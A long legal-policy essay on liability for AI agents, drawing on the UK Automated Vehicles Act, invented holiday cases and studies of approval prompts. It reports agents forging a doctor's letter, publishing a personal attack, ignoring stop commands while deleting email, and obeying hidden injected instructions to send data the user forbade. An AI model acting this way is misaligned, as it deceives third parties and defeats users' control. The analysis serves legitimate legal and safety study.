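The most defensible version of the case therefore rests on negligence. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Herbosch says taking care means choosing an agent suited to the task, supervising it where possible and reconsidering whether to keep relying on it. The freer and better informed the user's choice, the higher the standard. A doctor thoroughly warned about the limits of a simple scan-reading tool should face something close to strict liability. Someone who relies on a self-driving car should face a lower standard, because the car could go wrong in too many ways for anyone to make a fully informed choice. A general-purpose agent is more like the car than the scan reader, so by Herbosch's reasoning a lay user would owe a fairly modest duty.

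Scholars disagree about whether users can foresee enough to be negligent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds UK negligence law hard to apply to users, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. Herbosch and the Law Commission both answer this kind of objection by arguing that it is enough to foresee the category of harm. But Herbosch is discussing systems limited to specific tasks, and concedes that this answer may weaken as agents become more autonomous. An agent that manages heating, bookings and benefit claims can cause many categories of harm.

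*The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts, however, that users' liability will matter more as the dangers become widely known. Someone who has read about the Davos sponsorship has less excuse for giving an agent unlimited power to spend.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a "developer and/or deployer" is highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The "and/or" leaves open how to divide responsibility between them.

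### Would excused users be careless?

If the law excused users from everything their agents did, it would create what economists call moral hazard, because a user could pick the cheapest agent, give it a hasty instruction and unlimited access, and leave other people to bear the consequences.

Herbosch's analysis shows that the problem is most serious when the harm falls on someone other than the person relying on the agent. People who suffer the harm themselves already have a reason to be careful. But if a doctor relies on a faulty tool, the patient suffers, so the law has to give the doctor a reason to protect the patient. Herbosch adds that deployers should not be able to pass liability to the developer for harm caused by their own carelessness.

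On this reasoning, nobody needs a legal threat to check their own holiday dates. The argument for holding users responsible is stronger when Ben's agent endangers his neighbour's flat, and stronger still when it lies about his bicycle, because he gains from the lie.

Herbosch accepts much of the usual objection that a lay user cannot inspect or correct the agent's reasoning. People without relevant expertise may have no practical way to supervise an agent except through its explanations, and explanations produced after the event may not accurately reflect how the system reached its decision. Passivity is as much a problem with agents as it is in cars, and people also become less alert when a system warns them too often. Herbosch would therefore relax the standard of care somewhat for people overseeing routine tasks. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that holding the human principal accountable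 "supplies no deterrence" if preventing the harm was impracticable.

This reply is convincing about what happens inside the agent, but it does not cover the choices a user makes before the agent starts. Ben could have declined to connect the boiler, even though he could not have found the flaw in his agent's reasoning about it. The careless-use argument therefore supports treating users as the Act treats motorists, who keep some duties but do not answer for everything.

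Putting too much responsibility on users would also create a moral hazard for developers. Herbosch thinks it would be bad to encourage developers to design agents that emphasise the deployer's negligence instead of reducing harm. But these arguments are economic reasoning, and Herbosch does not measure how much less careful people become when the law excuses them.

### Separating the request from the conduct

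Keeping some duties for users makes sense only if we can tell their part in a task from the agent's. For cars, the Act does this by separating dynamic from non-dynamic duties. Anna tells her car where to go, but not how to take a corner or whether to stop at a red light. An authorised car should obey traffic law even if she is late for a flight. Because that law already set how the car must drive before she got in, nobody needs to study her request to know that it didn't include speeding.

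An instruction to an agent is different because it can cover how the agent pursues a goal as well as the goal itself. "Be firm with them" affects how the agent negotiates, and "don't bother me with details" affects what it decides without asking the user.

Booking a hotel also has no equivalent of the Highway Code. Some rules apply to everyone, such as the rule against obtaining money by lying, but many complaints about agents concern only what the user wanted. Renting a villa for £6,000 is legal, and it is a mistake only if the user did not want to spend that much. A court would have to interpret the user's request before it could decide whether the agent went wrong.

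Users cannot solve this by writing better instructions. Desai and Riedl explain that the more an agent's surroundings can change, the less completely anyone can specify what it should do. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has to avoid damaging the furniture even though its owner never says so. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that an agent has to interpret even detailed instructions and may not act as the principal expected. Interface leaves open whether the user should have written a clearer prompt or the developer should have built an agent that handles ambiguity better.

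One of Yao's cases shows how the two can become entangled. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution to a project was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, submit code, respond to comments and write a blog, with minimal prompts and no review before publication. Yao divides the incident into three stages: the operator chose a lawful goal, the agent turned criticism of its code into an attack on a person, and the system published the attack without anyone's approval. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. Yao's method can separate these stages, but applying it requires a good log and a court willing to examine it.

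The Act's test for bad driving would be hard to copy, because it leaves out offences that depend on intention. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty, so an equivalent test for agents would miss many of the false statements an agent might make. A workable version would have to treat a false statement made to obtain money as a breach by the provider, whether or not anyone was dishonest.

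### One holiday, three instructions

In this invented example, Nadia wants a week away in August with her husband and two children. Her agent can read her email and pay with her card. English courts have barely begun to consider cases like hers, and the taskforce's statement doesn't cover how AI systems form contracts, so the answers below are judgements about who should be responsible.

#### A precise instruction

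Nadia writes: "Book the 9.40 flight from Manchester to Faro on Saturday 7 August, returning on the 14th, and a two-bedroom apartment at the Hotel Mar. Spend no more than £3,200, and ask me before agreeing to anything else."

The flights, the hotel and the price are Nadia's choices. If the apartment is next to a noisy road, or she meant the following Saturday, the provider is not to blame. If she gives her 13-year-old's age as 11 to get a discount, she is responsible for the lie even though the agent typed it into the form. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* describes a similar position in agency law, where a principal is liable for harm to a third party when the agent follows instructions exactly.

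The provider should answer for it if the agent books 17 August, pays twice or goes over the limit. Each of these contradicts Nadia's written instruction, which is therefore good evidence of the mistake.

Even here, one act is hard to attribute. The booking form has a box to confirm that the travellers accept the cancellation terms, and the agent ticks it. Nadia asked for the booking, which required the tick, but she also told the agent to ask before agreeing to anything else, and she did not know that the terms ruled out a refund. She might well have ticked the box without reading the terms herself, which is a reason to treat the act as hers. That reason is weaker if the provider advertised an agent that reads the small print.

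#### A vague instruction

Nadia writes, "Book us a nice week somewhere warm in August, not too expensive." Desai and Riedl imagine a similar request, for a fortnight in Bora Bora with beach time and "some cool experiences", and the user in their story loves the result.

Nadia asked for a holiday and left the choice to the agent, so she cannot fairly reject a pleasant apartment in Crete because she was picturing Portugal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* accepts that a user may be able to foresee the steps a task requires, and paying a deposit is an obvious one.

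The provider should answer if the agent books an adults-only hotel after being told about the children, or tells a travel insurer that nobody in the family has a medical condition without knowing whether this is true. Nadia did not choose these acts and had no reason to expect them. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a general prompt does not establish the user's direct liability, because the decisions of the system, and of any other agents it uses, obscure the causal connection.

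The price is harder. If the agent pays £6,000 for the villa, the owner has seen a normal booking and may be entitled to rely on it. Whether Nadia can complain to the provider is a separate question. She set no limit, and Yao thinks a user who knowingly grants blanket payment authority may share the blame. But she said "not too expensive", and an agent with access to her email could probably have found out what the family usually spends.

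An agent can also cause harm while breaking no rule and serving its user well. Suppose Nadia's agent reserves rooms at five small guest houses to keep its options open, then cancels four of them just before the free-cancellation deadline. Nadia benefits without knowing about it. One traveller who does this is a nuisance, but an agent that does it for a million customers could leave guest houses empty in August. Only the provider can notice the pattern and change it, so it is better to treat the conduct as the provider's, even though each booking was in a customer's name.

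#### An instruction that invites rule-breaking

A week before the holiday, Nadia's husband finds that he cannot take time off. Their hotel booking is non-refundable. Nadia tells her agent to "get the refund whatever it takes". The agent asks the hotel politely, and the hotel refuses. The agent then writes that the couple's son is in hospital and attaches a forged doctor's letter.

Nadia made the polite request, and there was nothing wrong with it. Her responsibility for the lie depends on what she meant or was willing to risk. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a false statement by a chatbot could amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. If Nadia read the letter and let the agent send it, she is responsible for the deceit.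 If she did not, her words make it easier to accuse her of recklessness but do not prove it.

The provider is also at fault. A well-designed agent would refuse to forge a doctor's letter however the customer phrased the request, just as an authorised car should refuse to speed for a late passenger. In Yao's example, an agent's permission to send replies autonomously does not extend to inventing damaging claims about other people.

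Nadia and the provider may therefore both be responsible for the lie. The Act can move responsibility for the driving from the motorist to a company because the motorist contributes nothing to how the car drives. Nadia may have contributed something to the lie, so a rule for agents would have to allow both the user and the company to be held responsible.

The phrase "whatever it takes" is hard to classify. Many people who say it mean "keep trying", and it would be harmless from a customer whose hotel had burned down. Suppose the agent had instead told the hotel that Nadia would post a truthful but scathing review unless it paid. Some determined customers would do that themselves, so Nadia may have meant that, but the log would contain only her six words.

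### Duties an agent's user could keep

A rule for agents modelled on the duties a user-in-charge keeps might leave users with the four duties below. The wording is a draft adapted from the Act's approach, and none of it is law.

| Subject | Draft duty | Closest duty of a user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purpose | Do not ask for a result, or a way of achieving it, that would be obviously unlawful to a competent and careful user. | Not engaging the feature when the vehicle is obviously dangerous |
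| Honest information | Do not give the agent information you know to be false, and correct it if you learn that it is wrong. | Giving details after a collision |
| Permissions | Connect only accounts and money you are entitled to use, and heed clear warnings about what the access allows. | Being licensed and insured before setting off |
| Safeguards | Do not deliberately disable or evade a protection, or use an agent when you know that someone else has done so. | Not using a feature that works outside its limits because of tampering |

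Most people could meet the duty of lawful purpose. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests, in discussing access to online platforms, that an agent should be subject to the limits that would bind its user. Nadia can apply this test by asking whether she would be allowed to do the same thing herself. The word "obviously" would protect someone who asks for a flat in a city without knowing that short lets are illegal there, but it would not settle what "whatever it takes" means.

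Users can easily meet the duty to give honest information when they type in the facts themselves. It is much harder when the agent finds the facts in ten years of email, where a child's age or a passport number may be out of date. The duty should therefore cover only what the user supplies or confirms. If the agent guesses the answer to an insurer's question, the provider should be responsible for the guess.

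Permissions are the hardest part. Nadia can be expected not to connect her employer's travel account or her mother's bank card, but it is less realistic to expect her to predict everything an agent could do with both her email and her card. KPMG objected on similar grounds to expecting motorists to check software for faults. Nadia may also have forgotten by August what she allowed in March. Yao observes that a single permissions prompt at setup does little once an agent is acting over a long period.

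The draft deals with this by requiring users to heed clear warnings, but that could encourage providers to issue more of them. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce says an injured user's damages might be reduced for fault, such as failing to follow an AI system's instructions and warnings. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, report that the outcome of such arguments will depend partly on whether the user is commercial and how far they checked the AI's output. A court may therefore expect less of Nadia than of a travel agency. A warning should count against her only if it was specific, such as a message that the agent could now sign contracts without asking. She could not act on a general statement that AI makes mistakes.

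The duty to leave safeguards alone requires the least skill, because a user can breach it only deliberately, but tampering is hard to define. A motorist might use a hairdryer to fool a temperature sensor, while an agent's user may get past a safeguard just by typing a false claim to be testing the system. Such a claim should count as tampering, but switching on an autonomous mode that the provider offers should not, nor should an ordinary remark like "stop asking me about every little thing". The provider should not be able to define tampering as any breach of its terms, for the same reason that the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission refused to make the motorist's immunity depend on a manufacturer's conditions of use.

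A lay person could meet these duties if the law kept them this narrow. Nadia would have met them with both the precise and the vague instruction, so she would be excused even for the £6,000 villa booking and the false answer to the insurer. With the instruction "whatever it takes", she would be excused only if a competent and careful user would not have taken those words as a request to lie.

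## Whether a lay user can take over when asked

The duties drafted for Nadia mostly concern what she does before her agent starts work. Under the Act, a user-in-charge is also expected to take the wheel mid-journey after a transition demand. A similar rule for AI agents would be fair only if people who have stopped paying attention can understand a request and respond to it properly. Researchers have tested this in cars for more than a decade. The evidence on agents is much newer, and much of it comes from people who write software.

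### Taking back the wheel

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and watches a video while the car drives itself. The car then signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake deliberately. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people faced 18 simulated scenarios and reacted in 3.12 seconds on average.

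*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that suits every situation. One analysis it cites covered 520 cases from earlier studies and found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers tended to take over more slowly during mentally demanding activities and faster in urgent situations. Simulator results can also differ substantially from those in real cars.

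Average takeover times are a poor basis for a legal deadline, because a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites takeover times ranging from 2 to 26 seconds. Some of that spread is harmless, since drivers tend to take longer when the car gives them longer. But if the transition period were 10 seconds, the slowest users could lose their immunity before they had started to drive.

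A driver may also take over quickly but drive badly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which they understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds. More warning doesn't help indefinitely. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

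A user who has fallen asleep is in a worse position to take over. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied 24 volunteers who had slept for about four hours the night before. The volunteers napped in a simulator for up to an hour, until a tone and a voice told them to take over within 30 seconds. Those who woke from anything deeper than the lightest stage of sleep made more driving errors than when they had stayed awake. The result supports the proposed ban on sleeping while in charge, because 30 seconds is three times the international minimum takeover time for lane-keeping systems.

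A government-published review of research on takeover times, available to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, found that 10 seconds' warning might be adequate but that there was no single accepted figure. Some respondents doubted that users could safely take over a moving vehicle without a much longer warning, because they would be tired and out of practice. Others wanted shorter warnings in emergencies. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested basing the warning period on what the user may do while not driving, such as eating, texting or watching a film.

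Since the evidence didn't produce a number, the commissions wanted each company to give the regulator data on how likely its users were to miss a transition demand, and to explain what the car would do if they did. The company would therefore have to show that ordinary people could do what the law expected before the law relied on them to do it. Based on the research so far, most people who are awake can take over a car, but some will need longer than others and some will drive badly at first.

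### The moral crumple zone

Scholars use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and its maker. The comparison is with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Htin also calls such a person a "liability sponge" in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

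The standard example is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. An Uber test car misclassified a pedestrian and hit her. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received probation.

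Htin argues that the public and the courts focused on the driver's distraction, although inattention is a predictable result of asking someone to supervise a system that usually works. The driver still bears some blame, because she had accepted a paid job watching the road. But Uber's safety arrangements depended on sustained attention, which people are bad at.

Under the British Act she would be a driver, because she had to watch the road. When the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission decided that a user-in-charge should have to respond only to a transition demand, they saw a risk that companies would fill any longer list of events with whatever their cars could not handle, and then blame users for the cars' failures. Their rule limits how much blame can be shifted onto users, but Anna still risks prosecution if she ignores a valid warning.

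An approval prompt could do the same to the user of an AI agent, and much more often. Each click records the user's agreement, whether or not they understood the request.

### How an approval prompt differs from a transition demand

| | Transition demand | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The car's system, when it needs the user to drive | A setting, the agent's own assessment or a separate automated check |
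| What the user must do | Take control and drive | Usually accept or refuse one step, after which the agent continues |
| What the user must understand | The road and the traffic, which are visible | The effect of the step, which may depend on earlier steps the user never saw |
| What qualifies the user | A driving licence | Nothing |
| How long the user has | A fixed transition period | Often as long as they like, unless a price or deadline expires |
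| What happens if nobody answers | The car must deal with the situation safely, and the user's immunity ends | The agent may wait, give up or go ahead, depending on the product |

The agent's main advantage is that it can often wait. Anna's car can't pause at 70 mph while she thinks, but Nadia's agent can hold a request to pay for a villa until she has finished dinner. The worst likely result of the delay is a higher price. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the major agent platforms as converging on this approach, with the agent pausing before a consequential action and resuming only after a person makes an explicit decision.

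Waiting can still cause harm if the agent stops at the wrong point. Suppose Ben's agent cancels his home insurance on Friday and then asks permission to buy the replacement. If he doesn't see the message until Monday, he is uninsured all weekend. The agent should have asked before cancelling, or bought the new policy first. Ben has no say in the order of these steps, so his slow reply is a poor reason to hold him responsible for the gap in cover.

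The user's response is also physically easier than a driver's, because pressing "no" doesn't take quick reflexes. Some systems require more than a yes or no. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can either request confirmation or return control to a person, who changes the details or supplies missing information before the agent acts. The second option is closer to taking over the driving.

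Understanding the request is harder. Anna can see the lorry blocking her lane when she looks up, but someone who reads an approval prompt carefully may see nothing wrong, because the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send this file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives no sign that the file contains data the user told the agent not to send.

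Other requests need expertise. Ben might have to approve a policy that settles claims "on an indemnity basis" without knowing that the insurer would deduct money for wear and tear. He didn't have to pass a test on insurance before using the agent, which he may have bought because he finds insurance confusing.

Agents also work fast and can do several things at once. Eight participants who supervised screen-operating agents in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live display, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. A person might stop one slow agent in time, but not five fast ones. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo an email it has already sent or a photograph it has already deleted.

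### What people approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse each of the agent's actions, and they approved 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. About a third let the agent read their private messages, look at recent bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet. Almost nine in ten let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, so not every approval was a mistake. Excluding that call, they still approved about a third of the unrequested actions. Participants spent roughly eight seconds on each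 decision.

Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When they were then asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two-thirds. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when people may be less careful, though it may feel cautious. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control.

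These people supervised imaginary accounts for about 11 minutes. They might have been more careful with their own money, but less careful if they had supervised for long enough to get bored.

The design of the prompt makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A full log of the agent's earlier steps reduced this to 33%, and a display that connected those steps to the likely consequence reduced it to 24%. The difference between the last two results could be due to chance, and the researchers call their findings exploratory.

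With the best display, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. A provider that used the conventional prompt would have some difficulty blaming the user for a mistake that a better prompt could have prevented.

Repetition seems to make users worse at taking over when asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

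Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own files. But a lay user probably understands technical commands less well than a professional tester does. If a provider knows that most people miss an obviously dangerous request, it can't reasonably treat a customer's approval of one as proof of carelessness.

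Another of Anthropic's figures is more encouraging for a duty to respond. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people pay attention when a decision is occasional and clearly matters, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. Nadia might read one page that sets out the hotel, the price and the cancellation terms, even if she would click through 30 separate prompts about the same booking without reading them.

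Users also admit to inattention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, fewer than half said they read the requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since people tend to understate their own carelessness.

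Attackers could exploit this. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. The harmful request would then arrive when the user was least likely to read it.

### From approving to interrupting

Many users stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and prompts with too little information for an informed decision contributed to 31; some reports involved both. In Anthropic's August data, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent began with permission checks switched off.

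Experienced users seem to supervise agents by intervening instead of approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an earlier Anthropic study, found that they let the agent run and stepped in when they thought it necessary. Blockchain News reports that new users in the study approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used the agent about 750 times. It also reports that interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9% over the same range of experience. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped their agents when necessary.

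Users who let an agent work and step in when it goes wrong have not simply stopped caring, since this may be more effective than approving every step. But they have to watch the agent, which the Act does not require of a user-in-charge. This approach also suits a programmer at a desk better than someone who delegated their shopping so they could do something else.

An interruption helps only if the user notices the problem and the agent stops. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully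 more accurate. A user can therefore sincerely try to check an agent's work and still be wrongly confident that it is correct.

A user may also be unable to stop an agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to, although she had noticed the problem and responded correctly. A car that ignored its driver's attempt to take the wheel would plainly be defective, and the agent seems defective too.

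Supervision may also become harder the longer people rely on agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies an idea from 1983, the "irony of automation". As a system does more, its human supervisor gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when it fails. If Nadia's agent fills in every insurance form for ten years, she may no longer recognise a wrong answer. Drivers can lose their skills too, but they had to demonstrate them at least once. The argument draws on research on many kinds of automation, and nobody has yet followed ordinary users of AI agents for long enough to test it.

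### When nobody is there to ask

A user-in-charge is at least in the car when it prompts them to take over. An agent's user might be in another country, in a meeting or asleep. Sebastian Heyneman was asleep when his agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, so a prompt could have helped him only if the agent had waited until morning.

People are increasingly running agents unattended. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Anthropic's coding agent grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes within three months. By August 2026, the self-driving company Nuro was using the agent to run research overnight. In late October, Anthropic announced that the automated check would replace step-by-step approval as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, including some that individuals can buy. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks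 risky ones while the agent looks for another route.

Someone who is asleep while an agent works is not in a position to control it in any useful sense. The closest category in the Act is a no-user-in-charge journey, on which a company must detect and respond to problems. Owning the account doesn't put the sleeping person in control of the agent, just as owning a driverless car doesn't make someone its driver.

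If Ben has a phone, it is less clear whether he can take over, because he might wake up and answer. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission rejected a phone alert as a substitute for being in the car, but their reasons apply less strongly to an agent that can wait. A reasonable test is what the agent does before he replies. He is in charge of an insurance purchase if the agent prepares three quotes overnight and buys nothing until he replies, but not if it buys a policy at 3 a.m. without hearing from him.

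The same agent could therefore move between the two categories several times in one task. It needs nobody in charge while it gathers quotes, may need Ben when it chooses a policy, and needs nobody again while it monitors the renewal date for the next 11 months. For each consequential step, the legal test could be whether the agent had asked an available person a clear question and waited for the answer.

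Providers might object that Ben chose to go to bed while his agent was running. That would be a good argument if the provider had told him to stay and watch, but it is a weak one if the provider sells the agent as something that works overnight. His going to bed also doesn't show whether he wanted a particular policy.

### What evidence would settle the question

Current evidence suggests it is reasonable to expect lay users to answer a few clear questions about decisions they care about, without time pressure, but not to catch the errors in a long series of prompts. There is little evidence on cases between these two, because many of the studies involve programmers, simulated accounts or short sessions.

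A better trial would follow ordinary customers using their own accounts for several months. With their consent, the provider would occasionally insert a request that contradicted their instructions, and block the action if they approved it. Researchers could then compare how many people noticed the fifth such request with how many noticed the fiftieth. They would also need to report the slowest responses and the unanswered requests, because averages don't show the users most likely to suffer from a strict rule.

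The trial should also test whether legal responsibility changes behaviour. Researchers could tell half the participants that they would lose part of their payment for approving a harmful request, which none of the experiments described here did. A duty to check would prevent harm if those participants caught many more errors than the others, but if they caught no more, it would only determine who pays for the harm.

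Another group should see a single summary before each important commitment, while an automated check handles everything else. In a comparison cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the way people supervised computer-use agents had more effect on how many problematic actions they encountered than on how well they corrected them. If the summary and the automated check prevented most of the harm, there would be little reason to make users inspect every step.

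Lawmakers would still have to decide how many missed errors make a duty unreasonable. They could start by asking providers how often users fail to respond and what happens next, as the commissions wanted to ask car companies. Anthropic's study shows that a provider can collect such data, but consumers need results for payments, bookings and personal messages as well as computer commands.

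## Whether a general-purpose agent could be authorised and its operator licensed

No authority approves AI agents before they go on sale, which is one of Interface's reasons for reducing users' liability instead of removing it. The motorist's immunity depends on official approval of the car, so Parliament would need a way to authorise agents before it could give their users the same immunity. The Act's method of authorisation would work fairly well for an agent with one job, but not for one that can do almost anything on a computer.

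### A draft authorisation

The draft below follows the Act's structure and includes a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Element | Draft rule for an agent |
|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | In its authorised mode, the agent acts at least as lawfully, honestly and carefully as a careful and competent person doing the same task for someone else. |
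| Permitted tasks and settings | The authorisation lists the tasks, accounts, tools and spending limits. The agent cannot go outside them while the mode is on, and the user can always see whether it is on. |
| Safety case | Before launch, the provider shows that the agent meets the standard in those settings, even if a website contains hidden instructions or the user ignores a prompt. |
| Monitoring in use | The provider logs consequential actions, reports serious errors promptly and submits new evidence before changing the underlying model. |
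| Suspension | The regulator can withdraw one task, one setting or the whole mode. The agent then stops at a safe point and tells the user what remains undone. |

Suppose Nadia has an agent that only buys groceries. It can order from three supermarkets, have the shopping delivered to her home and spend up to £120 a week.

The draft suits this agent. A careful person shopping for someone else would stick to the list, choose sensible substitutes and not sign up for a delivery subscription. Examiners could test the agent by building imitation shops, hiding instructions in product descriptions and running thousands of orders. If the regulator suspended the agent, Nadia could do the shopping herself, just as the owner of a car whose authorisation was suspended could still drive it.

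The spending cap limits how much money a user can lose, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying a £3 jar of sauce containing peanuts, which could kill a child with an allergy. The authorisation would need a separate rule for allergies, such as a ban on substitutions, and another for alcohol.

The regulator would also have to decide how many errors to accept. If the agent made no serious errors in 30,000 realistic test orders, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. With a million customers each ordering once a week, a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 100 serious errors a week.

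### An agent with full use of a computer

If Ben's agent could open any program, file or website that he can, a regulator would have to compare it with a careful and competent person doing tasks as different as filing a tax return, answering a solicitor's letter and deleting old photographs.

The draft fails when the regulator tries to list the permitted tasks. If the list covered everything Ben might want, it would exclude almost nothing, and the regulator would be approving whatever the agent turned out to do. A short list would make the approval meaningful, but the agent would no longer be general-purpose.

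*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes that companies tell a regulator which actions an agent can take and how many it can take in a row before a person must intervene. It considers an agent not yet fit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each one is safe. Companies already offer agents that operate a whole computer, so this rule would remove existing products from the market.

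The EU's AI Act has the same difficulty. It puts extra duties on systems intended for certain high-risk uses, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is hard to know in advance how people will use a general-purpose agent. It is also unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category by describing a different intended use, or whether authorities can consider how customers actually use the system.

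Section 3 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is a further obstacle, because it requires officials who authorise a type of vehicle to define it so that their assessment applies equally to every vehicle of that type. New cars of the same model are nearly identical, but two copies of Ben's agent would start to differ as soon as their owners connected different accounts, so evidence about one might not apply to the other.

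Monitoring would be intrusive, because a full log would record much of what Ben does on his computer, including letters to his doctor. Suspension would be crude, since if the regulator switched the agent off entirely for being bad at buying insurance, some customers might be left with a cancelled policy and no replacement.

A compromise would be to authorise only particular modes, such as one for groceries, but some requests would go beyond a single mode. If Ben said "order food for Saturday's party and email the guests the menu", the agent would have to place the order, announce that it was leaving the authorised mode and only then open his email. That would be clumsy, but Ben would know that his protection covered the order and not the email.

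### What Waymo can count

Any authorisation depends on evidence that the system behaves well enough, and that is unusually easy to measure for self-driving cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than similar human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse.

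Outsiders can check such claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied roughly 50 million miles of Waymo driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). This variation supports the British government's preference for evidence from comparable places.

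California withdrew Waymo's permission to run driverless cars on one kind of road despite the company's good record. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

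Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

This was the second freeway pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. California will now keep the restrictions until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

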